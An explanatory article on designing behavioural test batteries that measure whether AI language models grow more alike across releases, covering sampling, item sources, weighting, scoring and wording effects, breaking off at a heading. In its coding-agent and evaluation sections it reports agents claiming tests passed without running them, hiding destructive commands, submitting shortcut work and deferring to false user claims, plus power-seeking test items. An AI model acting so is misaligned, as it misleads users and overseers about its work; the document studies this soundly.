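# Designing behavioural test batteries to measure whether AI models are converging

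## What does it mean for AI models to converge in behaviour?

AI language models converge in behaviour when different models' responses become more alike over successive releases. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Researchers look for convergence by asking many models the same questions and comparing the answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak".

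That figure shows that the models are alike when asked about trees. It doesn't show whether they have become more alike over time, or whether they would also agree about a moral dilemma or a job applicant. To answer those questions, a researcher needs a behavioural battery, which is a fixed set of prompts that covers several kinds of behaviour and is given to every model in the same form.

### How a model arrives at an answer

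A user sends a model some text, called the prompt, and the model returns a response. It generates the response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same model can answer the same prompt differently.

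A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before computing the probabilities, which widens or narrows the gaps between the scores. Suppose that at temperature 1 "oak" is four times as probable as "pine". At temperature 0.5 it is sixteen times as probable, and at temperature 2 it is twice as probable. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

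One response is therefore a single draw from a distribution, and a fair comparison needs several. Parikh gave each model each prompt eight times and requested a temperature of 1, though the companies that serve models do not reliably apply the settings researchers request. Parikh also repeated the census with greedy decoding. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model whose answers had been the most unusual, moved considerably closer to the other models, which suggests that a good part of its apparent originality came from the wide spread of its draws.

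The probabilities come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from public web collections that rival developers also use. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied a common sequence: supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, then training on answers ranked by preference, then reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct output.

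Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests after every stage of training, and found that a model's repeated responses already read like paraphrases of one another after supervised fine-tuning. To test whether fine-tuning had caused this, they fine-tuned a base model on examples that included odd metaphors, such as one comparing time to a sandwich. When asked 100 times for a metaphor about time, the model still most often wrote that time is a river (48% of responses). They conclude that fine-tuning brings out and amplifies preferences already present after pretraining. If so, models pretrained on similar text may end up with similar preferences. However, the experiment covered only five topics and one base model, and the model did adopt an implausible metaphor once the training set contained five to seven copies of it.

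### Three kinds of similarity

One model repeating itself, as with the river metaphor, is different from two models agreeing, and both are different from models coming to agree more over time. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call the first "intra-model repetition" and the second "inter-model homogeneity". An invented example shows how the three differ. Three developers each have an earlier and a later release, and each release answers each prompt four times. Where the table has a single list, both releases gave the same answers.

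| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Similarity within a model | Similarity between models | Change across releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a tree | oak, four times | pine, four times | birch, four times | 100% | 0% | none |
| Name a colour | red, blue, green, gold | green, red, gold, blue | blue, gold, red, green | 0% | 100% | none |
| Name an animal | earlier: cat, dog, fox, owl; later: cat, dog, fox, horse | earlier: cow, hen, pig, bee; later: cow, hen, pig, horse | earlier: elk, bat, yak, ant; later: elk, bat, yak, horse | 0% | 0%, then 25% | up 25 points |
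| Name a tool | hammer, four times | hammer, four times | hammer, four times | 100% | 100% | none |

Here, similarity within a model is the share of pairs among its four answers that match. Similarity between two models is the share of answers their lists have in common, regardless of order. On trees, each model repeats its answer, and no two models agree. On colours, no model repeats an answer, but all three draw on the same list. Only the animal answers converge, and they are still mostly different afterwards. The hammer answers are identical, but they have not converged, because they were identical to begin with.

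In tests of real models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in eight runs out of eight, but most of Parikh's panel (the set of models that receive the battery) gave other answers. For tools, 95% of the answers were "hammer", making it the modal answer, or the most common one across the panel. Parikh found no panel-wide trend across releases after controlling for model tier, meaning whether a model is its developer's large flagship or a smaller, cheaper version. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen lines moved towards the modal answers, while the newest generation of Claude moved away. Many papers use "convergence" for high similarity at one time, but "behavioural similarity" is a clearer term for that, and "convergence" is better kept for a rise in similarity over time.

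Behaviour here means what a model outputs. Capability is whether that output is correct, which is what a capability benchmark scores. Two models can both score 80 out of 100 whether they miss entirely different questions or give the same wrong answers to the same ones. Any tree is a correct answer to "name a tree", so a capability benchmark would leave it out, but the item can still distinguish models by which tree they name.

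Behaviour also differs from internal representation, the patterns of numbers inside a model as it processes text. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models' outputs may become more similar while their internals stay distinct. It also seems possible for two models with much the same internals to answer differently because their developers post-trained them towards different styles.

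"Convergence" has two other uses that are unrelated to this subject. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) study linguistic convergence, in which a model adapts its style to its user's. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources.

### Why people measure it

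The oldest motive for studying convergence is a worry about institutions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region that grows a single crop, but the paper shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its ranking. Each firm can rank candidates with its own evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the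 combined value of the two hires would be higher if both firms used their own evaluators. This can happen because, when the firms share a ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same flawed list instead of getting a fresh judgement from an independent ranking.

For applicants the concern is rejection everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, named this outcome homogenization and gave it a measure:

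H = (share of people who fail with every decision-maker) ÷ (product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates)

If three employers each reject half of all applicants independently, all three will reject one applicant in eight. If they actually all reject one in four, twice the expected share, H is 2. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components produce a higher H. Shared training data reliably raised it. Building on the same large pretrained model gave mixed results, which depended on how the developer adapted the model to its task.

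Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later provided field data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They analysed about 4.2 million applications processed by one vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on online games. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The finding shows that systemic rejection happens in practice, but it comes from one company's small classifiers and gives little indication of how common the problem is among language models.

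Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, come closer to that question. They had ten language models choose which of two candidates to call for interview, and compared the base and post-trained versions of each model. Post-training raised the share of applicants whom every model rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of the new agreement is probably good judgement, since Bone and colleagues trace it mainly to traits like skills and college major. But not all of it is, because the post-trained models were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten.

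In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether monoculture shuts more people out. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number end up jobless however the firms rank them. Even if every firm uses the same ranking, a candidate rejected by one may be hired by the next, because higher-ranked candidates may already have taken other jobs. They think a stronger objection to monoculture is that a single algorithm wastes information that several different ones would pool. Their argument about fixed numbers seems right for jobs, but it applies less where nothing is scarce. If every model gives the same bad medical advice, no fixed quota ensures that someone else gets good advice.

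A second reason to measure convergence is that developers often use one language model to grade another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges overrate weaker models that share their mistakes.

People also worry that convergence will reduce variety. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and a set of language models. Individually, the models did as well as the people or better, but their answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. Writers who each use a different assistant might still end up with a narrow range of ideas. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire to models from many developers. The flagships of 19 model families (each family is one developer's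 line of releases) scored 92.3% for agreement with one another, compared with 88.6% for elected politicians within the same party.

### The five parts of a battery

Any figure for convergence depends on five choices: the behaviours, the prompts, the panel, the scoring and the null. A mistake in any of them can hide real agreement or create apparent convergence, meaning agreement that comes from the test rather than from a disposition the models share.

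Barmettler's study shows how much the choice of behaviours matters. He also gave flagship models the official booklet's summary and had them vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the popular result 98% of the time, while xAI's Grok, which voted no on all but three proposals, matched it 60% of the time. A battery built on the questionnaire alone would have missed that difference between the models. The referenda required a yes or no, whereas the questionnaire also allowed "rather yes" and "rather no", which may explain some of the difference.

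The wording of a question can shift many models' answers in the same direction. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 45 models to judge choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat. Ending the question with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised the rate of agreement with the user by about 25 percentage points on average. Compared with a neutral phrasing, "maybe?" raised it in all 45 models. If a whole battery were written in that tentative tone, the measured agreement among models would be partly due to the wording.

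Including related models in a panel can inflate measured similarity. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors. Wenger and Kenett began with 22 models, including seven versions of Phi and five of Llama, and 39 of the 231 possible pairs came from the same family. For their statistical tests, they cut the panel to seven models, one per family. Related models can also distort comparisons over time. If the later panel contains more models from the same family than the earlier one, average similarity will rise even if no developer has changed anything.

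Scoring errors arise when the measure picks up something other than the behaviour of interest. While piloting the census, Parikh tried a measure based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It ranked Baidu's ernie-4.5 as the model with the most distinctive content, but the ranking turned out to reflect long-windedness and formatting. When the prompt allowed only one word, ernie ranked in the more conformist half of the panel.

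The last part, the null, is the similarity expected if the models shared nothing beyond answering the same prompt competently. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to screen applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the twentieth power, or 0.3%. But all 20 firms were filling the same job description, and competent screeners should reject many of the same people. Using random choice as the null therefore counts agreement that comes from competence as monoculture. A null that attributes too much agreement to competence would instead hide a bias that all the models share.

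## Which behaviours should the battery cover?

Choosing the behaviours is a sampling problem. A researcher who reports that two models behave alike has usually tried a few hundred prompts, or fewer, but is making a claim about a far larger population of situations. To draw a fair sample from that population, the researcher needs a sampling frame, a list that represents it as an electoral register represents a country's voters. Nobody has a list of everything a language model might do, so researchers have instead taken prompts from logs of real conversations, borrowed questionnaires written for people, drawn up their own lists of traits, and had language models write the test items.

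### Prompts from real conversations

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, the prompt collection for *Artificial Hivemind*, from WildChat, a public archive of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They kept the 37,426 single-turn English requests that were sent to a GPT-4 model, were 15 to 200 characters long, and had not been flagged as toxic or harmful. GPT-4o then removed gibberish, greetings and questions about the model itself, clarified unclear wording, and classified each remaining request as open-ended (several right answers) or closed (one right answer). The 26,070 open-ended requests became Infinity-Chat, and the other 8,817 were closed.

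To see what people were asking for, Jiang and colleagues labelled about 100 requests by hand and grouped the labels into 6 categories and 17 subcategories. GPT-4o labelled the rest. One request can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Subcategories, with share of requests |
|---|---|
| Creative content | not divided (58.0%) |
| Brainstorming | not divided (15.2%) |
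| Open-ended questions | analytical (22.6%), hypothetical (22.2%), abstract (10.0%), philosophical (3.5%), ambiguous everyday (2.6%) |
| Alternative perspectives | controversial (2.5%), value-laden (2.3%) |
| Alternative styles | writing genres (38.5%), communication styles (3.2%) |
| Information-seeking | explanations (23.6%), skills (23.5%), problem solving (19.3%), recommendations (11.0%), personal advice (4.1%), decision support (2.2%) |

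The shares are approximate, because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 74.7% of the time. This is still the best of the four frames for a claim about what ordinary users see, since ordinary users wrote the prompts.

The filters leave gaps. Removing harmful requests removes most of the occasions on which a model would refuse. Single-turn requests can't show how a model behaves over a long conversation, and a 200-character prompt gives it no files to edit or programs to run. Creative writing takes up much of what remains, and a random sample of 100 requests would contain only two or three value-laden questions, far too few to compare models on values. Researchers can fix that last problem with stratified sampling, drawing a set number of requests from each subcategory. But this can't restore what the filters removed. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that English prompts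 from WildChat probably under-represent other languages and cultures.

### Questionnaires written for people

Psychologists already have short questionnaires that measure personality and values, and these are easy to give to a language model. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) had nine models complete seven of them, 157 items in all, five times in Chinese and five times in English. The seven included a standard personality inventory, a survey of moral concerns, and scales for social dominance (support for some groups ranking above others) and sadistic impulses.

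The data from Shao and colleagues can support a claim that the models are similar or a claim that they differ. Most of the models scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and fairness, and low on dominance and sadism. But they differed measurably on 19 of the 20 dimensions scored, and a classifier given only the answers from one round of questionnaires could identify which model had produced them 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

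Questionnaires over-represent self-description, and a model's self-reports may not match what it does. Many items also make little sense for software. Shao and colleagues tried each item up to five times and still got no valid answer in 13.3% of cases. The rate was 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Items about extraversion often went unanswered, whereas items about dominance and sadism almost never did. Dropping the unanswered items therefore skews the sample towards questions with a socially approved answer.

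Critics doubt that such questionnaires measure anything stable in a model. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, cites Tosato and colleagues' finding that trait scores can shift with a model's size, its reasoning mode, the order of the items and the preceding conversation, but credits Serapio-García and colleagues with the fullest attempt to check these tests for reliability and validity in language models. Shao and colleagues reply that a questionnaire can be useful even if the model has no personality, as long as the model's answers are repeatable and distinctive. In their data, two rounds of answers from the same model were much more alike than rounds from different models.

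That reply holds for repeatability, but only under fixed conditions. Shao and colleagues sent every item as a separate request with no conversation history, so order and history couldn't affect the answers, but the study doesn't show how large those effects would otherwise be. When they reworded the instructions, the models kept much of their profiles, but some scores changed, most of all those on moral concerns. They ran the reworded round more than two months after the original, so updates to the models may explain part of the change.

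A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named after. Shao and colleagues call this validity "provisional" for language models and leave open when the scores predict behaviour in other tasks. Until someone shows that they do, similar scores are evidence only that models answer questionnaires alike, so questionnaires should be a small part of a general battery.

### Traits chosen by researchers

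A researcher can also start from a list of traits that seem to matter and write prompts for each. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models with 21 prompts. Ten test reasoning and awareness of what can be known. Two measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, by including a false premise such as a flat Earth. Four probe personality, four are paraphrases that test consistency, and one requests balanced arguments about a policy.

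Pei and colleagues conclude that large models are converging on core reasoning while sycophancy varies dramatically. This may be right, but 21 prompts are weak evidence for it. The judge gave each model's two sycophancy responses 0 to 2 points each, so only five totals are possible and one point changes a model's score by 0.25. The large models' scores ranged from 0.25 for Grok-4 to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. Claude Opus 4.1 was also the judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of the models tested, led the design of the experiment.

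The personality result is weaker still. Pei and colleagues adapted the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types, and found that 16 of the 18 models fell into two types. One of the four letters in each type depended on how the model answered a request for a three-day travel plan, with a day-by-day itinerary counted as a "judging" style. But an itinerary is the obvious way to answer that request, so much of the agreement may be apparent convergence.

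A list of this kind over-represents what the people who wrote it already suspected and misses behaviours they didn't think to name. Bosnjakovic compared 18 models on 18 dimensions and found that 11 of the 15 possible pairs of developers differed by a meaningful margin on moral sycophancy, while none of the 10 pairs did on softening the truth to calm a conflict. Testing either dimension alone would have given a badly misleading picture of how much the developers differ overall.

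Overlapping traits can make results look more consistent than they are. Bosnjakovic found that developers ranked in much the same order on 14 dimensions that describe flaws. Five of the 14 are forms of sycophancy and two measure false balance (treating unequal positions as equal), so half of the list covers only two flaws. This overlap probably accounts for some of the consistency, which Bosnjakovic finds striking on the grounds that the dimensions have little in common. There was no consistent order on the dimensions that describe value leanings, such as attitudes to economic inequality.

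Researchers can take the list of traits from the behaviour specifications that AI developers publish, which *SpecEval* (2025) uses to audit those developers' models. This makes the list less arbitrary and adds qualities such as empathy that few benchmarks test, but it limits the battery to behaviour that developers have written down.

### Items written by language models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) popularised a cheaper approach, in which language models wrote most of the test questions. One part of the collection, on risks from advanced AI, has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as the inclination to seek power. People wrote roughly a third of those questions.

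*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post from the summer 2024 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, reports that human-written and model-written questions often give different results, even though they were written for the same categories. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. That was the largest gap, but the average across categories was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

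The post gives reasons to doubt the human-written questions. Both sets had errors, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades text) rated the model-written questions slightly higher, at 8.1 out of 10 against 7.2. Generating new questions with a stronger model and steering it towards the topics in the human set narrowed the gap between the two sets to 2 or 3 points, so part of the difference seems to have come from subject matter. Model-written items over-represent the topics and phrasings that the generating model tends to produce, and 24,500 of them may cover a narrower range than the number suggests.

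The post also describes limit testing, a check that any battery could use. The researcher tells a model to give the most power-seeking answer it can, then the least. If the response doesn't change, the question is probably confusing, mislabelled or so extreme that the model always refuses. Such a question would make every model look the same in a study of convergence.

Later work tries to make generated items more natural and less dependent on one author. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) argues that fixed, simple prompts often feel unnatural, and offers adaptively generated questions and a human-verified benchmark. Bosnjakovic had several models write candidate items and used independent LLM judges to filter them.

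Some test developers have gone further and let a model run the whole test. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) studied Petri, an automated auditor that tries to elicit a chosen behaviour from a target model. Petri sometimes elicited less of the behaviour when it was given a codebase to work with. The practitioners in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) worried that an agent that generates test scenarios might become repetitive. That paper recommends keeping versions of such agents and evaluating them alongside the model under test.

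A live auditor is useful for finding problems but poorly suited to measuring similarity, because it has a different conversation with each model. It seems better to have several models propose test items in advance, have people check them, and then freeze the set.

### A coverage grid

Since each frame has blind spots, researchers building a broad battery should start with a grid of behaviours and fill each row from whichever source can supply it. The eight-row grid below is a proposal, and a researcher with a narrower claim could use fewer rows.

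| Behaviour | Example | What to compare | Likely source of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open choices | Pick a word | the word chosen | user logs, short written prompts |
| Factual questions | When did a given treaty take effect? | the answer, especially if wrong | existing benchmarks, closed user requests |
| Value trade-offs | Should a doctor break a confidence to protect a third person? | the option and the reason given | scenarios that set values against each other |
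| Advice | Should I help pay for my partner's house? | the recommendation | user logs |
| Refusals | Write me a backdated doctor's note | full help, partial help or refusal | researchers' lists |
| Conduct in long conversations | A user insists for four turns that 5 × 9 = 54 | whether the model gives way, and how | scripted conversations |
| Actions with tools | An instruction contradicts a project's documentation | changes to files, and the model's account of them | test environments |
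| Style | responses to the other items | length, formatting, tone, hedging | no separate items needed |

The word choice, the doctor's note, the false sum and the contradicted documentation come from Parikh's low-cost assays, short fixed tests meant to be run repeatedly on new models. The question about a partner's house is adapted from a request in Infinity-Chat.

One item per row would not be enough, because models can agree in one situation and differ in another of the same kind. Parikh tested 14 set-ups of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. Most never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut in any of 12 runs. But when a user insisted on something the documentation contradicted, some went along in all six replies without mentioning the conflict, while others never did this. A battery with a single coding task could have shown near-unanimity or a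 sharp split, depending on the task.

The number of items a row needs depends on how precisely it must measure agreement. If two models would agree on half of all possible items of some kind, the agreement measured on n independent items has a standard error of √(0.25/n). With two items, the standard error is 35 percentage points, which makes the measurement nearly useless. With 50 items it falls to 7 points, for a 95% margin of about 14 points either way, and with 200 items the margin is about 7 points. Near-duplicates add much less precision than these figures imply, so 50 varied situations are better than 200 rewordings of ten.

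### Why open questions reveal more

The rows also differ in how much we can learn from a single agreement. If two models each answer a factual question correctly 90% of the time and have nothing else in common, both will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. But if a question has 20 acceptable answers and unrelated models pick each with equal probability, two of them will match only 5% of the time.

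If two models share a disposition so fully that they always give the same answer, they are 1/0.81, or about 1.2, times as likely to agree on the factual question as the unrelated pair. On the open question, they are 1/0.05, or 20, times as likely to agree. These ratios multiply across independent questions, so about 14 agreements on factual questions provide as much evidence as one agreement on the open question.

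Real preferences are less even than in this example. People also think of "oak" more readily than "hornbeam", so unrelated models would match more than 5% of the time, and the advantage of open questions is smaller. The number of acceptable answers also varies widely among prompts that look open. When Jiang and colleagues asked people to estimate the number for a sample of prompts from Infinity-Chat, 35% of the ratings were "more than 20" and 19% were "fewer than 3". A battery's designers should collect such estimates before testing any models.

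The battery should still include factual questions, because they usually have many possible wrong answers. If two models give the same wrong date for a treaty, that agreement is informative in the same way as a match on an open question. Correct answers also help check whether two models differ in disposition or only in ability.

### Weights decide the overall score

Once each behaviour has a similarity score, it is tempting to combine the scores into a single number. The usual way is a weighted average:

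overall similarity = (weight of behaviour 1 × its score) + (weight of behaviour 2 × its score) + …

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose that two models score 0.85 on style items and 0.40 on value trade-offs, and that the battery covers nothing else.

| Weight on style | Weight on value trade-offs | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.83 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.63 |
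| 20% | 80% | 0.49 |

Every row uses the same models and responses, but the conclusion ranges from "very similar" to "about half alike". The top row shows a realistic danger. Value-laden and controversial questions make up at most 4.8% of Infinity-Chat, so a battery that weighted behaviours by how often users ask about them would almost hide the disagreement over values. Unequal numbers of items can also skew the weights unintentionally. Averaging over all items at once gives a behaviour with 400 items eight times the weight of one with 50.

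Changing the weights between years can also create a false trend. If style makes up 20% of the battery's weight one year and 80% the next, measured similarity rises by 27 points even though the models haven't changed.

The right weights depend on the purpose. Weights based on user traffic make sense for a claim about everyday use, while a hospital choosing between models would want to give much more weight to advice and refusals. Researchers should fix the weights before they see any responses, since anyone who picks them afterwards could report any figure between 0.40 and 0.85. They should also publish the score for each behaviour next to the overall figure, so that a reader who cares mainly about values can see the 0.40.

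## How should the prompts be written and given to the models?

Once the behaviours and their weights are settled, the researcher has to turn each row of the grid into prompts. The first step is to choose the reply format, because it limits how the answers can be scored. In the low-cost assays, Parikh uses three formats and chooses among them by how much interpretation the behaviour needs.

### Three formats for the reply

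The simplest format restricts the reply to a discrete choice, such as one word, or yes or no. A short program can check whether replies match, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so anyone can recompute the score without a language model. But a model has to pick a side even where it would otherwise have declined. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on an earlier two-option values test in which GPT-4 was allowed to answer freely, and five of its six replies favoured neither option. Restricting replies can also change which models look unusual. When Parikh dropped the one-word rule from the census, the most common answers mostly stayed the same, but the ranking of models by distinctiveness correlated only 0.58 with the original (1 would mean the same order).

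The second format leaves the reply open. A person reads a sample of transcripts and writes a codebook, which is a list of labels with definitions, such as "warned the user". LLM judges apply the labels to every transcript, and a person codes a separate sample to check them. Parikh reports the agreement between judges and person as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

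If two raters agree on 90% of transcripts and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. In the assays, the labels behind the main findings had κ values of 0.80 to 0.87, except the label for whether a model cites its own rules or nature, which had a κ of 0.54.

Those figures probably overstate how well the judges agree with people. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), six judges from three companies labelled every transcript, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it. Three people coded 50 of the transcripts and agreed with one another less than the judges did (0.46 against 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that allows more than two coders). Parikh then reviewed the disagreements between people and judges and revised the human labels. The published kappas compare the judges with these revised labels, which Parikh calls partly circular. Before the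 revision, κ for self-citation and for one kind of warning was only 0.34 to 0.38 for two of the three people. Researchers should publish the kappas from before and after any such revision for each label, and be wary of comparing models on a label that people can't apply consistently.

The instructions given to a judge model are also a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models under five rewordings of those instructions. On reading-comprehension questions, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, but on open conversations their ranks never changed. This is surprising, since one would expect questions with right answers to be easier to grade.

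The third format is a task environment that records what an agent did, so researchers can compare the record with the agent's own account. This comparison matters because users often read only the account. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studies cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported.

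All three formats are cheap to run. At September 2026 prices, the assays that send prompts directly to a model cost a median of three cents per model, and the agent tasks cost about two dollars per configuration.

### What a coding agent did and what it said

In Parikh's coding-agent assay, the agent receives a small project and a one-line instruction. Each project contains a right way to do the job, a shortcut that makes the work look finished, and a check that the agent never sees. The scenarios test whether the agent admits that a job is only partly done, whether it works out which is wrong when a test and the code conflict, and whether it goes along with the user when the user contradicts the project's documentation. Parikh ran 14 configurations through six scenarios, three times each, and scored the results with counts and fixed lists of phrases.

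One count compares the agent's final message with its command log. It flags a run if the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command and never mentioned it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI was flagged in 5 of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2. Most configurations were never flagged.

The results also differed between harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, manages the text it sees and controls when it stops. When a user insisted on something false, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in OpenCode. This difference is suggestive, but the samples are tiny. If the harness made no difference and the replies were independent, a gap that large would still appear about 18% of the time.

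Every model should run in the same harness, and ideally in a second one as a check, because the harness can change how models fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 programming tasks in each of three harnesses. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the types of failure differed considerably. In OpenHands-SDK, Qwen settled on a plausible but wrong solution 6 times and MiniMax did so 8 times. In Goose, neither model did this, and most failures came from the agent getting stuck and stopping. A researcher who ran a whole panel in OpenHands-SDK might conclude that the models share a habit of submitting faulty work, when much of the habit comes from the harness. The choice of harness also affects the budget, since OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens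 per solved task as Goose.

### How much do small changes matter?

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues asked models to rate 71 statements from two personality questionnaires on a scale of 1 to 5. They presented the statements one at a time within a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers, and repeated this in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to 0 to minimise random variation. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, ratings of the same statement had a standard deviation above 0.3 across the orders.

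Tosato and colleagues take this as a sign that current models may lack any genuine behavioural consistency. That seems too strong, because a model that rates a statement 4 in nine orders out of ten, and 5 in the other, has a standard deviation of 0.3. But the instability is large enough to affect a similarity study, because two models could match on a statement in one order and differ in another.

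They also tried 100 rewordings of each statement. In the four models above 50 billion parameters, rewording added to the variation caused by reordering, but it had no clear effect in the 19 smaller ones. Seeing earlier answers made the small models much less consistent but the four large ones more consistent. When models reasoned before answering, their ratings usually became more variable. Four large models are too few to establish how size affects consistency. Sending each item in a new conversation, as Shao and colleagues did, easily avoids the order effect, though this doesn't suit items meant to test long conversations.

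An error made earlier in a conversation can also affect later answers. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, pressed Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, until it accepted a false answer to a question it had earlier got right. When they asked again, it answered correctly in 16 of 46 cases with the whole conversation in its context, and in 42 with only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. They found no significant effect in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested, so keeping earlier turns in the context could make models look more different than they are.

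Evidence is mixed on how much the order of answer options affects models' answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the options on survey questions moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that models favoured options later in the list. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order effects were mostly small, but for gpt-5-mini they reached 23.3 percentage points on yes-or-no questions.

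GYROval shows how option order could create apparent convergence. Each item describes a scenario with two defensible actions, and a model's score is the share of its choices that fall on a designated side, such as the secular one. In 129 of the 141 items that an automatic check could classify, the designated side was the second option. Two models that share only a habit of picking the second option would therefore seem to share values. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but their records omit how many items and models it covered. Presenting each item in both orders equally often is safer. The software package *QSTN* (2025) does this automatically and can also relabel the options and paraphrase the questions.

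Models can still be compared despite these effects. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that changes to the model's role and the scenario's topic could move scores by more than 20% of the scale while leaving the models in broadly the same order. Comparing models under identical conditions therefore removes much of the problem, but not all of it, because the gap between two models can double without changing their order.

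### Why one wording is not enough

Suppose a battery asks whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence to warn someone in danger, and two models answer three versions of the question.

| Wording | Model A answers "warn" | Model B answers "warn" | Chance that one answer from each will match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the doctor warn the person? | 90% | 30% | 34% |
| Surely the doctor should warn the person? | 100% | 90% | 90% |
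| Should the doctor betray the patient's trust? | 80% | 0% | 20% |

A researcher who used only the "surely" version would report near-unanimity, and one who used only the "betray" version would report a sharp disagreement. The average across the three versions is 48%. Wording has a similar effect on real models. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found that adding "right?" to a question lowered the rate of agreement by an average of 7.1, 1.4 or 17.0 percentage points, depending on how the neutral version was worded.

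The remedy is to use several wordings of each prompt, compare the models within each wording, and then average the results. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) shows that using more wordings can shrink an artefact of phrasing. Adding paraphrases of the answer options in a science test reduced the gap between Qwen2.5-72B's English and Spanish scores from 4.4 to 1.9 points, and Nemotron-3-120B's from 4.0 to 2.7.

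Two or three paraphrases may not be enough to reveal the full spread. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the share of questions on which models gave the same answer every time kept falling as the number of paraphrases rose to five. Averaging can't remove a slant that every paraphrase shares. As with the items, it is better to have several authors write the paraphrases and a person check them, and the set should include wordings that lean each way.

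Researchers should then look at the results for each wording separately. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests models' originality in inventing alien creatures, compares the ranking of models under its original prompt with the rankings under five handwritten rewordings. A convergence study could likewise compare its similarity scores across wordings and publish the range.

### More prompts or more samples?

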